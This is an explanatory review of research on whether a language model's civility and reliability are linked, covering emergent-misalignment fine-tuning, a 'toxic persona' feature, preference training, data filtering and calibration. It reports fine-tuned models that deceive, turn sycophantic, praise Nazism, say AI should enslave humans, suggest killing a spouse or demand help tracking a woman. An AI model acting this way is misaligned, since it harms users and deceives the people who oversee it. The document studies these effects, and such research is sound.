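*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a 2025 forum post, describes an experiment that comes close to testing this. Its author, who posts as megasilverfist, had one model explain topics taken from Wikipedia article titles. A second model added frequent swearing to the explanations while keeping them accurate to the originals and just as helpful. That model and a third then checked each result and rejected any that insulted the reader, added speculation or demeaned a group of people, which left about 2,000 examples. The author fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on these and another on the original clean replies, then asked both open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.

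The model trained to swear also lost its polite assistant manner in other ways. When a user said only that they were bored, it insulted them and then offered to help, even though the filter had excluded insults to readers from the training data. It also expressed selfish or eccentric wishes and proposed radical redistribution of wealth, which it defended by citing the benefits. Some of its answers were incoherent.

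An automatic grader scored many of these answers as badly misaligned. The author reread the 75 it rated worst and found 10 clearly malicious and 2 merely selfish. In one of the nastier answers, the model demanded help tracking down a woman who had left. The author likened the model to a person who swears a lot, whereas models trained on insecure code tend to behave like cartoon villains. The copy trained on clean replies gave no malicious answers.

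The post is a small study of one 8-billion-parameter model. The author did the judging, and relatives spot-checked ten of the ratings. The post doesn't report whether the model became less accurate, which matters most here. Asking the swearing model and the clean one the same factual questions would be an easy way to test this.

The finding about graders may matter more than the finding about the model. The first grader gave 10 out of 100 to a profane but harmless description of the Svalbard seed vault. The author then switched to another grader and told it to judge content and intent and not to treat profanity as misalignment. The bias against profanity shrank but persisted. In the author's judgement, which is only one person's, 63 of the 75 worst-rated answers were neither malicious nor selfish.

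Many studies of steering and fine-tuning use language models as graders. If a grader marks down rude wording when it is supposed to assess content, the results will show a correlation between rudeness and bad content, even if the tested model's rude answers are no worse than its polite ones. Experiments on tone and honesty therefore need answers that a program can check against a reference, or graders that see neutrally worded versions of the answers.

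In September 2025, megasilverfist (*megasilverfist's Shortform*) described plans to investigate what swearing changes inside the model. One hypothesis was that profanity and harmful content work through different mechanisms. To test this, megasilverfist proposed extracting a steering vector from a model trained on one kind of norm violation and trying it on another. A simpler hypothesis was that swear words merely make certain continuations more likely. If so, an untrained model should behave the same way when it continues from the first swear word. These plans don't yet show that profanity and malice have separate directions.

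### Training a model to give wrong advice

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as praising Nazi ideology or asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. In GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. The models trained on insecure code also repeated common falsehoods more often on TruthfulQA and were more likely to deceive.

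The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Betley and colleagues review work in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. Training on false statements can thus make a model behave in ways that seem hostile, as one would expect if it linked unreliability with bad character.

But the graders in these studies looked for harmful content, not rude wording. One model told a user who was tired of her husband that having him killed could be a fresh start. The suggestion is monstrous but politely worded, and Perspective API might well give it a low toxicity score. So a high misalignment rate does not show that training on wrong advice made a model ruder. A direct test would score the tone of the answers separately.

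In the control experiments, the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, and the same flawed code didn't produce broad misalignment. Writing it no longer betrayed the user, which suggests that apparent intent matters more than error.

### The "toxic persona" feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and had GPT-4o write a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each question. Fine-tuning on wrong answers from any field caused misalignment, and fine-tuning on correct ones did not. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

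To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They compared each feature's average activation before and after the fine-tuning and took the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most. They then steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

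The strongest feature, feature 10, is most active on speech by morally dubious characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play an unrestricted persona. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, before the researchers' tests detected any misalignment.

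Training on wrong answers activated a feature for toxic speech, which looks like strong support for a link between inaccuracy and toxicity. The reverse effect was much weaker. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it more factually incorrect. If a single feature controlled both rudeness and inaccuracy, steering with it should have increased factual errors as well.

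In a separate test on events after GPT-4o's training had ended, however, the toxic persona did make the model invent more answers. The persona may have more effect on how often the model responds that it doesn't know than on its answers about facts covered in training. That would link the persona to honesty, but perhaps not to accuracy.

Feature 31, for sarcasm and satire, did increase factual errors. Sarcastic writers say false things on purpose and expect the reader to notice, so a model that imitates them will make statements that are false if a grader takes them literally. The way sarcasm works explains this link between tone and inaccuracy, so there is no need to assume that rude sources are careless.

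### Why wrong answers might suggest a bad character

Wang and colleagues propose that models learn many characters in pretraining, including unpleasant ones, and that fine-tuning strengthens whichever characters make the training answers more likely. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why consistent errors would favour a malicious character over a careless one.

| Character | Starting probability | How often it answers wrongly |
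|---|---|---|
| Careful adviser | 90% | 1% |
| Careless adviser | 9% | 30% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 90% |

After five wrong answers in a row, the saboteur's weight is 0.01 × 0.9⁵ = 0.0059, the careless adviser's is 0.09 × 0.3⁵ = 0.0002, and the careful adviser's is negligible, so the probability that the adviser is a saboteur is 96%. But if three answers out of ten are wrong, the probability that the adviser is careless is more than 99%, because a saboteur would hardly ever give seven right answers out of ten.

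Unreliable news sites are more like the second case, since much of what they publish is true, whereas emergent misalignment comes mainly from training sets in which every answer is wrong. Real models also distinguish between the cases less sharply than the calculation predicts. Wang and colleagues found some misalignment when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, although with insecure code it took 75%.

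Their tests on human writing support the same conclusion. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mathematics answers that people had got wrong and on insecure functions from real software. After they excluded incoherent versions of the model, misalignment stayed below 1%, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. People who get a sum wrong are mostly trying to get it right, so their mistakes would give a model little basis for predicting hostility. The researchers leave open whether more clearly malicious human text would have a stronger effect.

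Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the relevant features in four open models to a million web documents. Stories about villains, domination and harmful power recurred in the documents they retrieved. This suggests the association comes at least partly from stories in which bad characters deceive people, and need not depend on the weak correlation between rude and unreliable news sites.

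### One persona or several?

The simplest account of emergent misalignment is that all the bad behaviour comes from a single persona. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* provides the best evidence for it. Models trained on different harmful datasets learned the same linear representation of general misalignment. Getting a model to learn only the narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice while otherwise behaving well, required an extra penalty during training. The general solution fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbances, which would explain why ordinary training finds it. Vetter and colleagues also found that steering individual features could raise misalignment in well-behaved models to as much as 62% and bring misaligned models close to normal.

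Other results are better explained by several personas than by one. Wang and colleagues found ten features that produced different kinds of bad behaviour, at least six of them related to sarcasm or scathing humour. The features' directions were more similar to each other than those of random features, but far from identical. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd and satirical answers, while those trained on subtly wrong advice recommended fewer illegal acts.

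In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the aligned one every time, although they also gave many harmful answers. A model with a single villainous character should both give harmful answers and describe itself as misaligned, or do neither. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for these two behaviours were nearly perpendicular within every model.

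These results are compatible if a general direction raises harmful behaviour and other features determine its form. Similar probes worked on all the models Weckauff and colleagues studied, so the general direction may be shared even though harm and self-description are separate. Bad training could then affect both civility and reliability without a feature common to both. The more specific features that the training strengthened would determine whether the model insults the user and whether it gets facts wrong.

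A feature that combines civility with reliability may be more likely to be found among those that bad training weakens. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) repeated the earlier search for features whose activation had fallen. Restoring the feature whose activation had fallen most, which is associated with clear explanatory writing, reduced misalignment to below 1% in every model. Another feature, for advice, has a direction close to the words "responsibly", "reasonable" and "respectful". A model that used this feature for both careful and courteous advice would have something like the "good text" property.

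The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the words nearest a direction are a rough guide to what it does. Removing these assistant features from a normal model also had only limited success in making it misaligned, so the features seem to protect against bad behaviour more than their absence causes it. Steering the advice feature up and down while scoring politeness and factual accuracy separately would show whether it combines the two.

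### Training on human preferences

Developers commonly train chatbots on human preferences, which can change tone and truthfulness at once. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured both in four older models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They used about 100,000 pairs of replies in which people had preferred one reply as more helpful or less harmful than the other.

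The models first learned to imitate the preferred replies, then learned from the comparisons, through one of two standard algorithms, to favour them over the rejected ones. Li and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, taking the most toxic of five continuations for each of about 1,200 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. They measured truthfulness by accuracy on TruthfulQA, with four or five options per question.

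Toxicity rose slightly in the first stage and fell in the second, leaving almost no net change. Truthfulness fell by an average of 25%. That figure is probably relative, since the paper's 31% improvement in ethics matches a relative fall in errors from 56.8% to about 39%. If so, a model that began at 32% truthfulness would end at 24%, roughly what it would score by guessing.

The preferred replies help explain the toxicity result. Perspective API scored 5.7% of them as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the preferred replies therefore still taught the models some toxic language, and only the comparisons between preferred and rejected replies pushed them away from it.

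Truthfulness fell mostly in the imitation stage, before the models had learned from comparisons between more and less civil replies. This resembles the loss Shi and colleagues found after training on unedited chats, and it suggests that the fine-tuning data reduced truthfulness more than a preference for civility did. Agreement with stereotyped statements also rose, from below 40% to above 80%, which Li and colleagues tentatively attribute to sycophancy. A habit of agreeing with the user could lower truthfulness without changing toxicity.

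Toxicity barely changed, so the study can't show how a large improvement in civility would affect truthfulness. It does show that truthfulness can fall while toxicity stays about the same, so low toxicity after preference training doesn't guarantee accuracy. Shi and colleagues later tried a stronger intervention, rewarding a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model mainly for empathy. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty declined and it became slightly more sycophantic. They did only one run on one model, and the reward covered empathy, length and response quality but not correctness. Adding a reward for correct answers would test whether the model could become more empathetic without these losses.

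## What does filtering training data for one property do to the other?

Developers can delete some text before pretraining, instead of fine-tuning a model that has already learned from it. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual order as a quality filter, then the removal of duplicates, then a toxicity filter. Toxicity filters make a model's output much less toxic and its question answering slightly worse, while quality filters have roughly the opposite effects. But neither kind of filter measures reliability, and nobody seems to have filtered text by the reliability of its source and then measured the model's tone.

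### What the filters measure

A typical toxicity filter scores each document with Perspective API, which was trained on online comments that people had marked as obscene, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group. The developer then deletes every document that scores above a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.5 would have removed about 2% of the corpus examined in *RealToxicityPrompts*. The same cutoff removed 24% of C4, a cleaned web crawl from 2019, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023).

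Filtering out toxic text does little to make the remaining text more reliable. Suppose that half of all documents come from unreliable sources, that the filter deletes the most toxic 24%, and that toxicity and unreliability have a correlation of 0.1, as they do in tweets. Then 59% of the deleted documents come from unreliable sources, and the unreliable share of the remaining documents falls only from 50% to 47%.

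To filter for quality, a developer chooses a reference set of good writing, trains a classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web text, and keeps the documents that look most like the reference set. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) defines a document's quality score as a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the classifier is to place it in the reference set. GPT-3's reference set consisted of Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A false story in sober prose can resemble these sources as closely as a true one.

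Researchers rebuilt GPT-3's training-data filter and used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value implies that at any cutoff, the shares of reliable and unreliable articles passing the filter would differ by only about 2 percentage points. The filter therefore barely distinguished reliable outlets from unreliable ones, at least among popular news sites.

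The score did vary with style and topic. In opinion pieces from American school newspapers, using the first or second person lowered the score by about 5 points out of 100, and doubling the length raised it by 9. Pieces about the 2016 presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food. Courtesy could therefore slightly lower a text's score. The civil Courier text uses "you" and "us" to thank residents for their photographs, while the rude one has no first- or second-person pronouns.

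Newer filters often score educational value instead. A large language model rates sample pages from 0 to 5, and a small classifier learns to reproduce its ratings. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested three of these classifiers by having a model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. At the usual cutoff of 3, roughly 5% to 7% of documents changed from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier.

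Some of the increase may be deserved, since a clear page is probably easier to learn from than a messy one with the same content. Still, a Wikipedia-style version of the rude Insider text would drop the capitals and insults but keep the claim that eight cables snapped. It would be more civil and probably score higher for quality without being more accurate.

### How filtering changes a model

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, many of them on filtered versions of C4 or of the Pile, another large collection. They measured toxic output by having each model continue prompts and scoring the results with Perspective API. To test how well the models recognized toxicity, they fine-tuned them to identify offensive and hateful text. They also tested question answering on about thirty datasets. The table gives percentage changes relative to a model trained on all of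 C4.

| Text removed from C4 | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic 2% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Most toxic 5% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Most toxic 14% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Most toxic 24% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Most toxic 39% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Least toxic 8% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Lowest-quality 9% | +7.3 | −0.1 | +2.5 |
| Lowest-quality 16% | +10.4 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
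| Lowest-quality 27% | +11.1 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Lowest-quality 54% | +9.6 | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| Highest-quality 27% | +9.7 | −0.9 | −3.1 |

The strictest toxicity filter halved toxic output, and question answering got worse. Because the filter also changed what the model learned from, this result doesn't by itself show that civility makes a model less accurate. Longpre and colleagues point out that the filtered models trained on less text. That can't fully explain the decline, because removing the lowest-quality 27% of the data improved question answering, while removing the most toxic 24% harmed it.

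The kind of text that the toxicity filter removes probably matters more. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were 2.5 times as long as average, and they scored higher for quality than documents with low toxicity. Books, for example, tend to be well edited, and many contain strong language and sex. Deleting long, well-written documents could make a model worse at answering questions even if the model kept civility and reliability entirely separate.

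Question-answering tests mostly measure whether a model can find an answer in a passage or recall it. Truthfulness also depends on whether the model repeats popular falsehoods, contradicts its own beliefs under pressure or expresses too much confidence. A toxicity filter might affect any of these differently from how it affects question answering.

The increase in toxic output after quality filtering is less certain than it appears in the table. Longpre and colleagues give two sets of baseline scores for training on all of C4, one for each kind of filter, and the two differ by 4.5% on toxic output. Against the other set, the quality filters raised toxic output by only 3% to 6%. The increase is probably still real, since all four filtered models produced more toxic text than either baseline on harmless prompts. But removing the *highest*-quality text also raised toxic output, so quality doesn't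 have a simple relation to tone.

If the model represented reliability and civility as a single property of "good text", it should have become more polite when its training text improved. If anything, it became slightly less polite. But the filter selected for resemblance to Wikipedia and books rather than for reliability, so this result isn't strong evidence against a single property.

Filtering toxic text out of training data can make a model worse at recognising hostility. Longpre and colleagues found the largest drop on one of the harder sets of hateful statements, where the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 under the strictest filter. On ToxiGen, it fell by less than a point. A model that is worse at recognising hostility has less opportunity to treat it as a sign of unreliability, so toxicity filtering could weaken a link between the two. Longpre and colleagues could have tested this by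 asking their filtered models to judge the credibility of rude and civil texts.

These models were small and had a fixed amount of training, and filters may matter less at larger scales. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared filtered and unfiltered versions of a web crawl while varying both model size and training time. With enough training, a model of one billion parameters predicted text best when trained on the unfiltered crawl. Quality filtering may therefore help partly because computing power is limited. But a model that predicts text better won't necessarily behave better, since it can become very good at predicting rude and false text by learning to produce it.

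### Adding toxic text

If removing toxic text makes a model worse at recognising toxicity, adding some could make the property clearer to the model and easier to suppress later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this idea. They define the entanglement of a feature as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

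Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i*, scaled to length one. The measure ignores the sign because changing one feature also changes another that points the opposite way. It describes only directions, whereas Siu and colleagues used a measure of behaviour to assess the side effects of steering.

Superposition makes some overlap unavoidable. With *N* features in a smaller number of dimensions, *M*, at least one feature must have an entanglement of

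$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

or more. For 12 features in four dimensions, the bound is √(8/44), or 0.43.

Li and colleagues first trained a toy transformer with these numbers. Its training text came from three rules, each of which cycled through the same four symbols in a different order. Predicting the next symbol required both the latest symbol and the current rule. Each of the 12 combinations counted as a feature, and the model had only four numbers per token to represent them.

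Ten models were then trained on each of several mixtures in which one rule was rarer than the others by varying amounts. Features of the common rules had an average entanglement of about 0.8, well above the theoretical minimum. Features of the rare rule were more entangled, but their entanglement fell sharply toward that of the other features as the rule became more common.

In the toy model, rare features overlapped with others because the model had too little space, and the rules were unrelated. Rudeness and unreliability, by contrast, occur together. Suppose a clean corpus contains no rude text and is 70% reliable. A developer then adds posts that are all rude and only 20% reliable, until they make up a tenth of the total. Rudeness and unreliability then have a correlation of 0.31, three times the figure for tweets. The added text gives the model more examples of rudeness, which might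 separate it from unrelated features, but the correlation also makes the model more likely to associate rudeness with unreliability.

### Does the result hold in a language model?

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter OLMo models on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They kept the C4 text constant and added posts from 4chan, raising their share of the training data from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture.

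They then trained probes on every attention head to detect toxic statements from ToxiGen. Average accuracy was higher in the model with 25% 4chan text, by 0.67 to 1.18 (apparently percentage points), and more heads had especially accurate probes. The researchers counted 11 toxic items among the 50 vocabulary items closest to the toxicity direction in that model, compared with 6 in the model trained only on C4.

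They conclude from this that toxicity had become less entangled. But they computed their entanglement measure only in the toy model, and probe accuracy doesn't measure entanglement. If toxicity became a stronger feature, a probe could detect it more easily even if its angle to every other feature stayed the same. The probes therefore show that the larger model represented toxicity more clearly, but not that it represented toxicity more separately from other features.

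The steering results are more impressive. Li and colleagues shifted the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity at three strengths. They then used Perspective API to score the text the models wrote from 3,000 ToxiGen prompts and 3,000 from *RealToxicityPrompts*, whose prompts are the beginnings of ordinary web sentences. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. The last column gives the error in predicting web text (lower is better).

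| Training text | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, web prompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
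| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With strong steering, its toxicity score on ToxiGen prompts fell to 2.6, while the clean model's fell only to 19.8. But strong steering also made it much worse at predicting text. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means it typically gave the correct next token little more than half the probability it had before. For the clean model, that probability fell by about a quarter. Some of the decline in toxicity may therefore reflect worse writing.

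Comparing models with similar losses is fairer. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model both give a loss of nearly 2.9. At those settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen prompts (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on web prompts (14.3 against 13.3). Topic may explain why the results differ between the two sets of prompts. ToxiGen concerns statements about minority groups, and the 4chan posts came from the site's "politically incorrect" board, where such statements are common.

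The benefit also appeared beyond steering, when Li and colleagues trained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. After this training, the model pretrained with 10% 4chan text had toxicity scores of 27.5 on ToxiGen prompts and 13.0 on web prompts, compared with 38.9 and 29.7 for the clean model. The losses were almost equal, at 2.73 and 2.71. This is probably the best evidence that early exposure to toxic text makes a model easier to detoxify, because damage to the model's writing cannot explain the lower toxicity.

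### What 4chan cannot separate

A 4chan post is ruder than a typical C4 document, and its claims are probably less reliable. It is also shorter, more political and more likely to mention particular groups of people. If the model learned to separate "4chan" from everything else, its toxicity probe and steering direction would both improve, but the direction might combine rudeness, unreliability and topic. Removing that direction could change how the model treats factual claims as well as how politely it writes.

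The study doesn't measure this. Its appendix reports accuracy on eight tests of reading, science and common sense, and the averages stay at 51% or 52% whatever the share of 4chan text in the training data. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, scores rise from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at a 20% share, then fall to 31.4% at a 25% share. Random guessing would score 25%. None of these tests measures calibration or the tendency to repeat falsehoods, and all the scores come from models before steering. The accuracy of the detoxified models is unknown, except for what their prediction loss suggests.

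In another experiment, Li and colleagues prompted the models to be respectful and to avoid "perpetuating stereotypes or misinformation". This lowered the 4chan model's toxicity on web prompts from 46.1 to 24.8, but barely changed the clean model's. They scored the answers only for toxicity. Checking the same answers for false claims would have shown whether the models also followed the instruction to avoid misinformation.

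A researcher could test whether the 4chan posts' effect came from their tone, their accuracy or both by replacing them with four versions of the same material: accurate and civil, accurate and rude, false and civil, and false and rude. Each version would make up 10% of one model's training text. If training on rude posts made toxicity easier to remove whether the posts were accurate or false, tone would be responsible. If only the false, rude posts had this effect, the benefit would depend on combining falsehood with rudeness.

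### Training on false or sensational text

Other recent experiments change the accuracy of the training text rather than its tone. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, October 2026) compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matched truthful ones. At a dose of 1,000, eight models chose the false answer to a direct question 95.8% to 100% of the time. The false training had a much smaller effect on a later decision. In a card game that depended on knowing capital cities, it increased wrong choices by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

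Tian and Rizoiu also used a misleading claim from Facebook posts about arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. They varied the number of people in the claim and its wording independently. Models trained on the misleading wording asserted that people had been arrested even when the training text kept the number at 24. The same experiment with a civil and a rude wording would test whether tone affects what a model learns. Tian and Rizoiu measured factual answers and decisions, so their experiment doesn't show whether false text made the models ruder.

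*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) works in the opposite direction. It removes incorrect claims from fine-tuning documents, merges the remaining claims into new documents and measures how often the trained models hallucinate. It would be easy to measure the tone of those models' answers too. Because the filter removes individual claims rather than whole sources, it should change the style of the text less than deleting a rude website would.

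*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of how low-quality text affects a model's manner. The researchers continued pretraining four chat models on tweets, then repeated some instruction training. In one comparison, GPT-4o-mini separated junk, such as conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims and clickbait, from better tweets. In the other, the junk tweets were short and popular, while the control tweets were long and had no likes, replies or shares. The table gives the scores for Llama 3 8B.

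| Measure | Sensational tweets | Better tweets | Short, popular tweets | Long, unpopular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions, % correct | 42.6 | 47.4 | 41.6 | 46.2 |
| Agreeableness | 82.0 | 70.6 | 64.3 | 75.3 |
| Psychopathy | 46.1 | 25.8 | 75.7 | 39.7 |
| Narcissism | 20.9 | 24.2 | 47.0 | 21.9 |

Training on either kind of junk tweet lowered accuracy by about 5 points, but agreeableness rose by 11 points with the sensational tweets and fell by 11 with the short, popular ones. If accuracy and civility depended on one property, agreeableness should have fallen both times. The results also count against the idea that unreliable content makes a model nasty, because the tweets selected for length and popularity, regardless of content, worsened the model's personality scores more than the sensational ones did.

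This evidence is only suggestive. The personality scores come from multiple-choice questions about how to act in various situations, so they don't measure how rudely the model writes. The scores are also erratic. With a mixture of 80% sensational tweets, the psychopathy score was 9.3, far below the 25.8 for no sensational tweets. The sensational tweets also combined dubious claims with an attention-seeking style, so either could have caused the effects.

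Filtering may also work differently for facts than for civility. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained without text related to biological threats lacked the dangerous knowledge and resisted later attempts to restore it. It contrasts this result with studies in which filtering out toxic or harmful text gave no lasting protection. It speculates that the results differ because a model needs precise knowledge to describe a pathogen, but not to be toxic or to attempt a harmful request.

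By this reasoning, deleting the Insider from the training data could stop a model from learning that eight cables had snapped, but would hardly stop it from learning to call somebody a moron. Toxic output halved in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, but they measured it before any further training, so the result doesn't contradict this. If this reasoning is right, filtering would be a poor way to detect a shared feature, because accuracy and tone might respond differently simply because accuracy depends on particular facts and tone on general habits.

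### The combinations nobody has tested

Published experiments cover only part of the possible combinations of filter and outcome.

| Basis for selecting text | Tone measured afterwards | Accuracy measured afterwards | Calibration measured afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Longpre and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Question answering and general knowledge | None known |
| Resemblance to good writing | Longpre and colleagues | Question answering | None known |
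| Truth of the claims | None known | Tian and Rizoiu; *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* | None known |
| Reliability of the outlet | None known | None known | None known |

Labeling training text leaves the same gap. Li and colleagues tested two earlier methods, one that attaches a toxicity score to the text and one that attaches a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post", but measured only toxicity and prediction loss. Web-address labels identify the outlet a text came from, but not how often that outlet is right.

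A shortage of ratings no longer justifies leaving the last row empty. *CrediBench* (2025) provides labels for 662,000 web domains. Many of these labels would be unsuitable because they mark phishing or malware, which make a site dangerous rather than inaccurate. But the set also includes a misinformation category, and developers could add the expert ratings that Lin and colleagues compiled.

Filtering out unreliable outlets also removes rude text. If half of the documents are rude and half are unreliable, with a correlation of 0.1 between rudeness and unreliability, deleting all the unreliable ones lowers the rude share from 50% to 45%. Even a model with separate features for reliability and civility should then write slightly more politely. To prevent this, the developer could delete 10 of every 55 civil documents from the reliable outlets, which brings the rude share back to 50%. A control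 model would train on a random sample of the original text, matched for length, topic and severity of tone. If the model trained on reliable outlets still wrote more politely than the control, the difference would be due to the reliability of its training text.

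## Does a more civil model state its confidence less accurately?

Nobody seems to have made a model politer, warmer or less toxic and then measured its calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right. The case for a link rests on phrases that can express both politeness and uncertainty, such as "I think", and on separate findings about each. Those findings suggest opposing effects, since politeness could lead a model to hedge more, but the reward models used in training tend to penalise hedging.

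### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *M* is the number of groups, and |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of answers in group *m*. The other two terms are that group's accuracy and average confidence.

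Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers and gets 45 of them right (75%). It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 26 right (65%). Its calibration error is

$$0.6 \times |0.75 - 0.90| + 0.4 \times |0.65 - 0.60| = 0.11.$$

The model is overconfident in the larger group and slightly underconfident in the smaller one. The formula uses absolute values so that these errors add up instead of cancelling.

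A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to its answer or the certainty it expresses in words, and the two can differ. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that a model's probabilities can be perfectly calibrated while its language misleads. For example, a model might assign an answer a probability of 60% but state it as fact. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the probabilities of a model's tokens do not explain the confidence it reports. Civility is more likely to affect the wording than the probabilities, because a model expresses politeness through its wording.

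### Hedges as politeness and as doubt

In "I think two of the cables are corroded", the words "I think" may express real doubt or soften the news for somebody who has just said that the bridge is fine. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) reviews linguists' proposals that hedges show weak commitment to a claim and that they protect the listener's "face", or social standing.

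Hedging is weakly linked to politeness. In *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) had people rate the politeness of 4,353 requests between Wikipedia editors. The average request scored 0, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

| Feature of the request | Example | Average politeness | Share in the politest quarter |
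|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that you've done them" | 0.87 | 78% |
| "Please" in mid-sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 | 57% |
| Hedges | "I suggest we start with" | 0.14 | 28% |
| Factual assertions | "In fact you did link" | −0.38 | 13% |

Requests with hedges scored only a fifth of a standard deviation above average for politeness, and the share of them in the politest quarter was not significantly above the 25% expected by chance. Factual assertions had a larger effect, but "In fact you did link" also contradicts the reader, which may be why it sounds rude. Requests also differ from answers, so these scores are only a rough guide to what would make a chatbot sound polite.

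*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that earlier work on language models does not distinguish performed hesitancy from a genuine report of uncertainty. A hedge may also affect a model's probabilities. When *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) inserted "possibly" into statements, Gemma 3 models gave them better-calibrated probabilities.

Polite hedging can improve or worsen calibration, depending on how overconfident the model was before. Suppose readers take a plain answer to be 90% likely to be right and an answer with "I think" to be 60% likely. If a model states 50 answers plainly and gets 90% of them right, then puts "I think" before another 50 and gets 60% right, its wording has a calibration error of zero. If politeness training makes it put "I think" before everything, readers will take every answer to be 60% likely although 75% are right, so the error rises to 0.15. But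 if a model had stated everything plainly and been right only 60% of the time, adding "I think" to every answer would cut its error from 0.30 to zero.

Calibration error can also miss the loss of useful information. If readers of the model that always says "I think" learned that its answers are right 75% of the time, its calibration error would return to zero, even though the phrase no longer helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score would detect this loss. It averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In this example it rises from 0.165 to 0.188.

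### A direction for expressed uncertainty

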